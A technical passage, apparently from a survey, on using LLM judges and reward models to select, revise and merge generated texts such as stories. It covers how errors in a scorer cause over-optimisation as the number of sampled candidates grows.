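Here dₖ is the judge's verdict on attribute k, for example 1 if the first response has more of it and −1 if the second does. The weight wₖ shows how much the attribute matters, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability.

In an invented example, one story is funnier and the other is more coherent. With b = 0, a reader who gives humour a weight of 1.5 and coherence a weight of 0.5 picks the funnier story with probability σ(1.5 − 0.5) = 73%. A reader with the opposite weights picks it 27% of the time. Both readers agree on which story is funnier, and neither has made a mistake. But a judge that calls the less funny story funnier has made an error, and changing the weights won't correct it.

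### Panels and judges fitted to readers

A panel of judges, like a vote across different models, helps only if its members make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict 65% of the time. Real judges' errors overlap much more. Cao and colleagues' judges matched the reference labels 66.5% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, two of them would agree on about 55% of pairs, but they agreed on 74%. Some of the shared "errors" may come from questionable labels or from pairs that are hard for everyone. Whatever the cause, a panel corrects fewer mistakes when its members share them, and it can't remove a preference they all have, such as one for machine prose.

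Training a judge on actual readers' preferences is more direct. LitBench's trained reward models beat every prompted judge on Reddit stories, but their advantage carried over poorly to other kinds of writing. On five other sets of comparisons, which consist largely of edited machine-written drafts, the best LitBench model scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest.

Some of what the model learned was probably one forum's taste. Fein and colleagues found that detailed inner thoughts and self-referential storytelling predicted that a story would win on Reddit, while sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building predicted that it would lose. A search that used this model would poorly serve readers who love elaborate fantasy worlds.

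Reweighting needs less data than training a reward model. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts fixed and fitted only the weights to the preferences in each dataset. Fitting on all the training labels raised average agreement on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One of the 17 datasets was unusually easy to predict from style, and without it the average gain was about 4 points.

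In a smaller test with only 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting beat ordinary fine-tuning for all four judges and improved on the unadapted judge by 1.7 to 4.1 points. With all the labels, fine-tuning beat reweighting for three of the four.

Judging a pair of stories on 87 attributes, in both orders, takes 174 calls, so comparing 16 stories with one another takes 20,880. With six attributes, the same comparison takes 1,440 calls. The six-attribute version beat a rubric naming the same attributes for three of four judges and nearly matched it for the fourth. The six attributes need to suit the task. For stories, a user might start with humour, coherence and originality.

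Anyone who fits a judge this way should set aside some of the readers' choices for testing it. With 256 pairs set aside, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to show that a judge with 60% accuracy is better than guessing, but not that it is better than one with 57%.

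## Revising and merging drafts

If all 16 sampled stories have weak endings, the one the judge selects will too. *Revision* has a model rewrite a candidate, and *merging* has it write a new text from several. Both can produce something better than every sample, but they can also introduce mistakes that no sample contained.

Merging two drafts can introduce errors that neither contained. If the keeper's wife died years ago in one draft of a lighthouse story and narrates the other, a story that borrows from both may be inconsistent, even though each draft is consistent. Similarly, if one answer gives 1902 as the year a museum opened and another mentions that it closed after a fire in 1931, a careless merge might place the opening after the fire.

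*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured this kind of damage in long editing jobs across 52 professional fields. The three strongest of the 19 models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. If the damage were spread evenly, that would be about 1.4% per interaction, so one revision is much less risky than twenty. But the errors were few and severe, and one bad sentence can ruin a piece of advice.

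### A reward model trained on experts' edits

A program that revises drafts needs some way to tell whether a revision helped. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, first tested existing models on this. Their Writing Quality Benchmark has 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. Three of these are:

- Synthetic Mirror, which pairs passages by well-known authors with machine imitations and assumes that the originals are better.
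- LAMP, in which professional writers ranked machine-written paragraphs and edited versions of them.
- LM Arena, which has votes from ordinary users.

The other two contain short stories ranked by experts, and passages by prize-winning authors paired with students' imitations.

| Scorer | Synthetic Mirror | LAMP | LM Arena | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
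| Pangram, a detector of machine text | 100.0% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI o3, prompted | 67.7% | 41.4% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork 8B, a general reward model | 90.3% | 54.2% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with five examples | 39.5% | 40.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| OpenAI o1, prompted | 25.8% | 39.8% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 31.5% | 39.2% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 7.5% | 37.8% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

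Several prompted models did no better than chance, and GPT-4o preferred the machine imitation to the author's passage more than 90% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer judges in LongJudgeBench also had trouble with creative writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the reward model in the top row on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited and scored from 1 to 10, before and after editing. The model learned to pick the edited version from each pair and to predict both scores. It beat the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama models that the team trained on the same data, the best of which averaged 70.2%.

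The reward model's 74.3% average is an optimistic measure of its value for search, because a scorer can do perfectly on Synthetic Mirror just by recognising machine prose, as the detector did. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. LAMP is closer to what a search needs, and the reward model leads by a wide margin there, although it was trained on other paragraphs from the same collection. It did no better than chance at predicting LM Arena's user votes. It seems to have learned the preferences of trained writers, which may differ from those of the person asking for a story.

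### How much came from editing and how much from selection

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to edit in three steps. The model first lists the passages that need work and labels the fault in each, such as awkward phrasing. It then writes a replacement for each passage, and finally inserts the replacements into the draft. The rest of the draft stays unchanged, which limits the damage a bad edit can do.

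Some faults are riskier to fix than others. In one training example, the fault is a lack of detail in an ultrasound scene, and the replacement adds that the woman is lying on a table. That addition is harmless in fiction, but the same kind of fix in a news report could add a detail that nobody had checked.

For the test, GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The editing models produced 20 edits of each draft, and the program discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked the original, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set.

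| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Editing alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and selecting the best edit improved it by another 0.51, so three quarters of the gain came from selection. With 100 drafts, the standard error of these differences is roughly 0.08 to 0.14, depending on how much the three writers agreed. The gain from editing could therefore be chance, though the gain from selection is unlikely to be. The 0.17 also includes some selection, because the random edit came from versions that had passed the filter.

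The edits still contributed, since they supplied the differences that the reward model chose among. But the experiment didn't compare this method with having the reward model pick the best of 20 fresh drafts, so we can't tell whether editing one draft 20 times is better than writing 20 drafts.

The reward model is also more reliable when the score difference is larger. When two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than 3 points, this rose to 80%. A program can therefore keep the draft unless the edited version scores clearly higher.

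The margin matters because small edits barely change the score. When the team applied experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, each raised the median score by 0.2, a difference well inside the range where writers agreed only 55% of the time. A program that accepted or rejected edits one at a time would mostly be responding to noise. It is better to apply a full set of edits and compare the result with the original.

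The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank for all three kinds of writing and both drafting models. Its lead was clearest for fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts. This is consistent with the reward model's training data, which was mostly fiction and included no text by Llama.

### When a critic can name the fault

The editing models learned from experts which faults to look for. General-purpose models lack this training, and their feedback on stories is often generic, hard to act on and missing the most serious problem, according to *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026). Stahl et al. trained a model to give feedback that is specific to the story, improves it and addresses its most serious problem. In automatic and human evaluations on three story collections, this model's feedback beat that of leading models, including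 Gemini.

Poor criticism may explain why revision failed in JETTS. Judge-guided revision improved medical and science answers in Zhang, Li and colleagues' 2026 study, but the judge could consult a rubric for each question.

*CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a story's faults before rewriting it. One model estimates 304 features of the story, such as how it releases information and how it handles the ending. A second model, trained on sets of one human and five machine stories for the same prompt, scores how closely the features match human writing. The program tries changing one feature at a time, keeps the change that raises the score most, and repeats this up to five times. It then turns the changes it kept into instructions, such as delaying a revelation, and another model follows them to rewrite the whole story, keeping its premise, main characters and major events.

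These instructions worked better than a generic request to rewrite and better than the same number of randomly chosen instructions, including in a study with human readers. The comparison with random instructions suggests that the choice of faults mattered, not just having a list of things to change. But the search optimizes for resemblance to human stories, many of which are bad. A user who wanted a tidy fable with an explicit moral might prefer the unrevised version, although the scorer can take the original prompt into account.

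Repeated rounds of criticism and revision bring diminishing gains. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote stories and another criticised them. The first revision raised the average score most, and later ones added much less. The scores probably overstate the improvement, because the evaluation prompt identified the story as a revision, included the earlier feedback and asked the judge whether the story had improved. Each round can also introduce new errors, so one or two rounds seem a sensible limit.

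### Searching over plans

Editing sentences can't fix a dull idea. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared models given a 30-word outline with models given 150 to 200 words of detailed content for a passage only somewhat longer than that. On a retrained version of their reward model, median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 with the short outline. With detailed content, the newest models they tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 7.0. This suggests searching over the content before editing the prose.

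Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried an early form of this in *Tree of Thoughts*. They gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times on which was best. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. The method is two rounds of best-of-five. Because a plan is short and complete, the judge never has to rate half a passage.

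| Method | Average coherence score from GPT-4 (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Write directly | 6.19 |
| Plan, then write | 6.93 |
| Search over plans and passages | 7.56 |
| Write directly, then revise up to five times | 7.67 |
| Search, then revise | 7.91 |

Some of the paper's authors also compared passages without knowing which method had produced them. They found the searched passage more coherent in 41 of 100 pairs and the plan-then-write passage more coherent in 21, with 38 about equal. A split of 41 to 21 is unlikely to be chance, but coherence is only one part of good writing.

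GPT-4 scored revisions of a single draft slightly higher than passages from the full search. Yao and colleagues didn't have human readers check that result, and GPT-4 both revised the drafts for coherence and scored their coherence. They also compared the search only with single passages, not with the best of ten or twenty. The experiment therefore supports using more computation per passage, but it doesn't show that the plans were the best place to use it.

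*Creative Beam Search* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024) searches over wording instead. It generates several responses in parallel and penalises a token if other responses have already used it at the same position. The model that generated the responses, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then votes four times for the most creative of the top four, with the responses in a different order each time.

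Thirty-one computer science students entered their own requests and compared the search's output with an ordinary sample. In 217 comparisons, they preferred the search's output in 45% and the ordinary sample in 29%, and found the two too similar to choose between in the other 26%. The penalty is easy to evade because an extra space at the start of a response shifts every later token by one position.

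The judging step seems to have helped. When the model's vote overruled the response that beam search had ranked first, students preferred the search's response in 34% of all comparisons and the ordinary sample in 18%. When the vote confirmed beam search's choice, they preferred each in 11% of all comparisons. The numbers are small, and the prompts in the two groups may have differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

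### Pruning at each stage

A system that writes reports in several stages can search over options at each stage. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, built a system that summarises a dataset, draws charts from the summary and writes an interpretation of each chart. With five options at every stage, one run can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 reports, many of them based on poor summaries or pointless charts.

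To fix this, they have a judge at each stage discard a fixed share of the options. Discarding 60% leaves two options per stage and at most eight reports per run, and the system uses the saved model calls for more runs. With the total number of calls held constant, this raised the average report score from 61.64 to 65.86 out of 100. Discarding 80%, which leaves one option per stage, gave a lower average than discarding 60%. Discarding options at random made the reports worse, so the judges' choices did contribute information.

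The average score matters less to a user who reads only the best report. Pruning mostly removed bad reports, while the top scores stayed about the same. Four experienced data analysts also found it hard to tell apart the highest-scoring reports produced under different settings.

The evidence that the score is reliable is also limited. Gan and colleagues chose the final judge's instructions by comparing its rankings with the analysts', and found a Kendall correlation of 0.55, meaning they agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs. But that test used reports spread from the lowest score to the highest, which are easier to rank than close competitors. It also used GPT-4o as the judge, whereas the pruning experiments used the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano for both pruning and final scoring. Because the same model did both, some of the 4.2-point gain may reflect its biases rather than better reports.

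### Merging candidates

*LLM-Blender* (2023) was an early attempt to produce a response better than any in the pool of candidates. A ranking model chose the top few candidates, and a second model, fine-tuned for the purpose, wrote a new response from them. Newer models can merge candidates without special training. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (2025), Khairi, D'souza and colleagues put all the candidates in one prompt and ask a model to combine their best parts and drop the worst.

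They compared merging with best-of-N, using their own reward model to select and Command A to merge. They drew five samples per request in 11 languages, and GPT-4o judged the results against responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Command A merged its own samples, the win rate was on average 3.8 points higher than with selection, and merging did better in nine of the languages. For samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, the average advantage was 8.0 points, but this figure is harder to interpret because Command A is a much stronger model and may have added ideas that weren't in the samples.

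The clearest evidence that a merged text can beat every sample comes from translation, where each of the five candidates could be scored against a reference to find the best one. The merged translation scored higher than that candidate in German, Russian and Chinese. In the other seven languages, picking the best candidate every time would have scored higher than merging.

Merging needs candidates with different strengths. The first two rows of the table use one answer from each of five models, and the last row uses five answers from a single model.

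| Candidates and measure | Best-of-5 | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, geography questions, correct answers | 49.8% | 58.6% |
| Five models, general requests, win rate | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 only, general requests, win rate | 58.9% | 59.0% |

In the geography test, the best single model was right 48.9% of the time, and Command A, which did the merging, only 40.5%. The merged answers must therefore have used information from the other models. Merging five answers from DeepSeek-V3 was barely better than selecting one of them. Results on mathematics were mixed, as they were for Wang and colleagues' fine-grained self-consistency.

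Khairi and colleagues also found that small models merge candidates badly, even when they can rate them reasonably well. Merging with the much larger Command A instead of a 27-billion-parameter model raised the win rate by 5.5 points. Merging helped most with few samples, and the gains from both methods levelled off after about seven samples.

The win rates for general requests come from a language model judge, and such judges tend to reward coverage. A merged answer will usually cover more than any of its sources. Some readers will want the extra coverage, but others will get a long answer to a short question.

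Merging can also collect errors. Take an invented example with 20 useful points to make. Each of five answers includes any given point half the time, and each also contains one false claim of its own:

| Method | Useful points | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Return one answer | 10 | 1 |
| Merge everything | 19.4 | 5 |
| Merge points found in at least two answers | 16.3 | 0 |

Merging all the claims nearly doubles the useful content but raises the share of false claims from 9% to 20%. Requiring each claim to appear in two drafts removes the false claims here only because the five mistakes are all different. This rule also loses about three useful points, so a program might instead keep the claims that appear once and check them against a source.

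### A tournament of research proposals

Google's Co-Scientist combines selection, revision and merging in a loop. Its answers are research proposals, which nobody can mark right or wrong when the system writes them. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it, the loop works as follows:

1. **Generate.** The system reads the literature and proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal.
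2. **Review.** A model checks each hypothesis for errors and novelty, with access to web search.
3. **Rank.** Hypotheses compete in pairs, and for the leading ones the model simulates a debate before choosing a winner. Each starts with an Elo rating of 1200, a score borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. A lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%.
4. **Evolve.** A model writes new hypotheses by improving, simplifying or combining the leaders.
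5. **Summarise.** A model looks for recurring problems in the reviews and debates, and the system adds these to its prompts for the next round.

New hypotheses compete with old ones in the tournament and never overwrite them, so a bad revision wastes some computation but can't erase a good proposal. Any system that revises stories or advice could do the same by keeping the original in the pool.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's best ratings kept rising as it ran. But the ratings come from the system's own model, so they would also rise if the proposals were only getting better at winning its debates. In a small test, experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 goals they had set. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ordering would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be chance.

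Web search was the first of two checks from outside the model's judgement. It lowered the average novelty score that the system gave to already published ideas from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

The second was laboratory testing. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. From a separate list of more novel suggestions, experts chose three drugs, and one worked. That drug, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-leukaemia control cells, but less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the control. In a separate project on liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of three suggested targets had the desired effect in lab-grown liver tissue.

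These tests provide evidence that no judge model could supply, including evidence of failure. They don't show how much the tournament contributed, because experts chose what to test from the top-ranked suggestions, and nobody tested a sample of low-ranked ones for comparison. The drug results also arrived after the search had finished. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a later system with a similar tournament, proposes experiments that could distinguish between competing hypotheses and uses the results in later rounds of judging. For fiction, the nearest equivalent is to show the drafts to readers between rounds.

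### Choosing between the three

Merging suits long factual answers when the drafts contain different correct information. An explanation of a war's causes may combine the economic causes from one draft with the diplomatic causes from another, and the order of the parts matters less than their accuracy. The drafts should come from different models or prompts, since similar drafts leave little to combine. When drafts give opposite advice, such as telling an employer about an illness now or waiting, the merged answer should explain the disagreement, because a compromise may suit nobody.

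For fiction, selecting one draft is a safer starting point than merging several. A story depends on one voice and one set of events, and two good drafts may be good for incompatible reasons. The case against merging stories is based more on this reasoning than on data, because neither the main merging results nor the geography and translation tests isolate fiction. A writer who likes the ending of one draft and the narrator of another can ask the model for a new story with both. The model then uses the drafts as plans and can write in a single voice.

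Revision is worth trying when a critic can identify a specific fault, such as a missing side effect in a medical answer, a contradiction between two scenes, or a last paragraph that explains the joke. An instruction like "Make it more engaging" doesn't limit what the model changes or define when the revision is finished. If the fault is local, the program should replace only the affected passage. It can then have a judge compare the two versions in both orders, without labeling which is the revision, and keep the original unless the revision clearly wins.

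## How far to search and how to test the gain

Someone has to choose how many candidates a program generates, whether it selects, revises or merges them. The top score cannot fall as the pool grows, but quality may not rise with it, because a search for the highest score also finds the texts that the judge overrates most. *Over-optimisation* means searching so hard on a score that true quality levels off or falls.

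### What a noisy judge can gain

The expected gain from selection is again r × e_N, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, and e_N is the average highest score among N candidates. Scores and quality are both measured in standard deviations from their averages for the prompt. The formula assumes that they are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and expected quality rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of score.

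| Candidates (N) | Average top score (e_N) | Gain in quality at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

The winner's score greatly overstates its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-N is subject to the *winner's curse* known from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. In this model, adding candidates never lowers quality, but the gain becomes too small to justify the extra compute, since going from 16 to 100 candidates adds only 0.22 standard deviations.

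The correlation must be measured among candidates for the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Over all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good responses. The table below also includes five other judges, which scored a sample of 500 prompts. Its last column shows how much of a perfect selector's advantage over a random pick each judge recovered.

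| Judge | r over all responses | r within a prompt | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In the jointly normal model, the recovered share equals r within a prompt. The last two columns are close, so the formula seems a reasonable first estimate for small pools, though rare, extreme errors are unlikely to appear among only four responses.

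These responses came from different models or system instructions, so they probably differed more than samples from one model would. In a one-model pilot with only 24 prompts, the judge recovered just 2.2%. Easy comparisons also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered share from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among plausible responses.

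Picking the best of a group is also harder than choosing between two answers, because one overrated alternative is enough to make the choice wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents. The judges were less reliable at picking a verified answer from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed answer at a time.

### When more candidates make the result worse

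*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a score that equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the winner's lead then divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the correlation r between score and quality is 0.3, quality accounts for r², or 9%, of the lead. This share is the same for every lead, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. In the paper's experiments, quality eventually fell as optimization continued, so real scorers must break at least one of these assumptions.

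Rare, large errors are one possible cause. In an invented example, a judge has r = 0.3 on ordinary stories, but one story in 200 contains something that gets it the top score regardless of its quality. If the pool contains such a story, the program returns it. The gains below are in standard deviations above an ordinary story.

| Candidates | No such stories | They are of average quality | They are 1 standard deviation worse |
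|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

If the overrated stories are of average quality, the gain peaks near 40 candidates and then returns to zero, because nearly every large pool contains an overrated story. If they are worse than average, the gain becomes negative in a large search. Limiting scores to ten points doesn't prevent this, since an overrated story with a 10 is still chosen over a story that deserves its 9.

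*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the texts above it falls back to the average for all texts. If the errors are independent of quality and have a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those texts rises without limit.

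Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. They themselves doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

Bias can also make quality fall without any extreme errors. If the judge rewards something readers don't care about, that only lowers r. Bias does more damage when readers prefer a moderate amount of something and the judge favors more. Suppose readers like a story best with 10 similes, the model's stories average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores stories highest at 13. With 16 candidates, the selected story averages about 9.8 similes, which nearly corrects the model's shortage. The average rises to 10.5 with 100 candidates and 11.9 with 10,000, so a very large search overshoots what readers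 prefer.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026, ICML) analyses a similar case exactly. The writer is a linear regression model that makes random predictions around its best estimate. The judge gives higher scores to predictions with a smaller squared distance from its own target, and the program draws one prediction at random, favouring high scores. Every extra sample reduces the expected error if the judge's target is close enough to the truth, but a finite number of samples is best if the target is badly wrong.

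A slightly wrong judge can do better than a perfectly accurate one. If the model's predictions are too low, a judge whose target is slightly too high shifts the choice further toward the correct value. Halder and Pehlevan also found an optimal number of samples with real language models, but they used grade-school math problems from GSM8K, so the result is untested on open-ended text.

When r is negative, choosing between even two candidates lowers average quality. OpenAI's o3 agreed with annotators on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, which corresponds to r ≈ −0.25. If the same r held for stories from one model, choosing from 16 candidates would lower quality by about 0.44 standard deviations on average.

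### Measuring how hard a search pushes

To compare searches, researchers often measure how far a search moves the model's output from an ordinary sample. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the search makes the text it returns. For best-of-N it is

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation of this result assumes independent samples and no tied scores. It gives each possible text a rank u, the share of the model's samples that it outscores. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, while the rank of the best of N samples has density N × u^(N−1). For the best sample, the average logarithm of that density is log N + (N − 1) × average(log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so this equals log N − (N − 1)/N.

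The divergence is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. It is the same for an excellent judge and a useless one, so it measures only how strongly the search selects among candidates.

Gao and colleagues used it to chart over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to select responses to general instructions, and measured the gold score of each selected response. The gain closely followed

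gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, α is the initial slope, and β measures how quickly the errors take over. They chose this curve using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gain is 0.54 at 16 candidates, peaks at 0.60 near 150, and falls to 0.57 at 1,000 and 0.40 at 60,000. Over-optimisation is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N. At realistic pool sizes, wasted computation would be a bigger problem than falling quality for a user with this reward model.

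Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log(pM), K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, K is the divergence, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), a harder search can't raise this ceiling. If a reward model learned from 300,000 comparisons and p is one in a thousand, the limit is somewhere in the hundreds of candidates, give or take a constant factor.

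They tested the dependence on M, the number of training comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The prompts came from a broad chat collection that includes code and mathematics, with up to 8,192 candidates each. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right. Both fit much better than √M, which explained 80.3%. If the gain were proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The theory doesn't cover how to set N for a prompted LLM judge, which has no known M.

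### Bounds on the best number of candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a good target. Leaving out constants, and treating a slowly changing logarithm as part of A, the bound is

A/N + ε√N

A is larger when the model rarely writes answers as good as the target, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's own answers. As the number of candidates grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the scorer has more chances to overrate a bad one. With A = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is lowest at about 22 candidates, and halving ε raises that to 34.

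This is a worst-case guarantee, so it can't predict the best N for a particular judge. In the experiments, the results depended heavily on the scorer. With 8,192 candidates on GSM8K, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters lowered a small Phi-3 model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to single answers, while one with 7 billion raised it by 13.1%. The main tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and only a preliminary study covered the general requests in AlpacaEval.

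The best N also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a program that keeps sampling code until a solution passes the available tests. Even with unlimited samples, accuracy can't exceed the share of passing solutions that are correct.

They gave each correct solution 1 point, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed within the limit. With realistic penalties, the best limit was often below 10 attempts, even though the score didn't penalize computation. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so the first solution to pass is more likely to be wrong.

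The same reasoning should apply to advice, although this study tested only code. If a wrong medical answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A program that searches until some answer passes the judge will give more answers whose chance of being right is below 80%. For such requests, the program needs to be able to return no answer and refer the user to a professional.

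The best N would be easier to find if quality had at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as N grows, expected quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some of them. Suppose texts are good if the judge's scores for them fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles, bad from there to the 99.9th, and good above that. The chance of returning a good text is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. Quality turns twice, so a user who stopped at the peak at three would miss much better results from a very large pool. Such a judge may be unusual, but it is safer to measure how quality changes with N than to assume the shape of the curve.

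The evidence on over-optimisation comes from these settings:

| Study | Text | What stood in for true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | General instructions | A larger reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Chat prompts, including code and mathematics | A larger reward model |
| Khalaf and colleagues | General instructions | A larger reward model |
| Huang and colleagues | Mainly mathematics and multiple choice | Answer keys |
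| Stroebl and colleagues | Code | More thorough tests |
| Halder and Pehlevan | Mathematics | Answer keys |

Three of the six used open-ended text, but none focused on fiction or asked people to read the selected responses. It is therefore unknown at what point readers would notice a decline in stories.

### Capping the search or stopping early

The simplest control is a cap on N. A user can set it by collecting trusted quality scores for a few hundred candidates, plotting average quality against N, and choosing the smallest N close to the peak. Khalaf and colleagues automate this with HedgeTune, which uses pairs of judge scores and trusted scores to find where the expected gain stops growing. A universal cap makes little sense, since in Zhang and colleagues' study of medical and science answers, which used a judge with a rubric, the average gain was still rising at 40 candidates.

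Adaptive stopping spends less on prompts where a good candidate appears early. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new candidate as a box that costs money to open. The program stops once its best score reaches a threshold τ, which satisfies

average of max(score − τ, 0) = cost of one more candidate

At the threshold τ, the expected improvement from another candidate is just enough to justify generating it. The distribution of scores is unknown in advance, so the program estimates τ as it samples.

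Suppose scores follow a bell curve and another candidate is worth drawing only if it is expected to raise quality by at least 0.05 standard deviations. A program that ignores the judge's errors sets τ at 1.26 and draws about 10 candidates on average. But if r is 0.3, a rise of one standard deviation in the score brings only 0.3 standard deviations of quality. The expected rise in score must then be at least 0.05/0.3 = 0.167, so a program that accounts for the errors sets τ at 0.61 and draws about four candidates.

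On two collections of general requests, Kalayci and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer candidates. They measured success by the reward model's own score, so the result shows that they reduced computation but doesn't show whether over-optimisation occurred.

A model can also learn to predict whether another attempt would help. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (Manvi, Singh and Ermon, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether it would do better if it started over. The training used about 30,000 preferences from an existing reward model and included ties, which made up about 40% of pairs from the same model. With 16 samples, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 21% to 34%. With adaptive sampling, it achieved 74% of that gain using 1.2 samples on average.

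Better stopping probably doesn't explain all of that 74%. With an average of 1.2 samples, at most a fifth of prompts got a second sample, and nearly half of those would have had to turn from losses into wins for stopping alone to account for the gain. The method also adjusts the temperature as it samples, which may account for some of the improvement. The training preferences came from a reward model, so the system can learn that model's mistakes about when to stop.

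### Selecting less greedily

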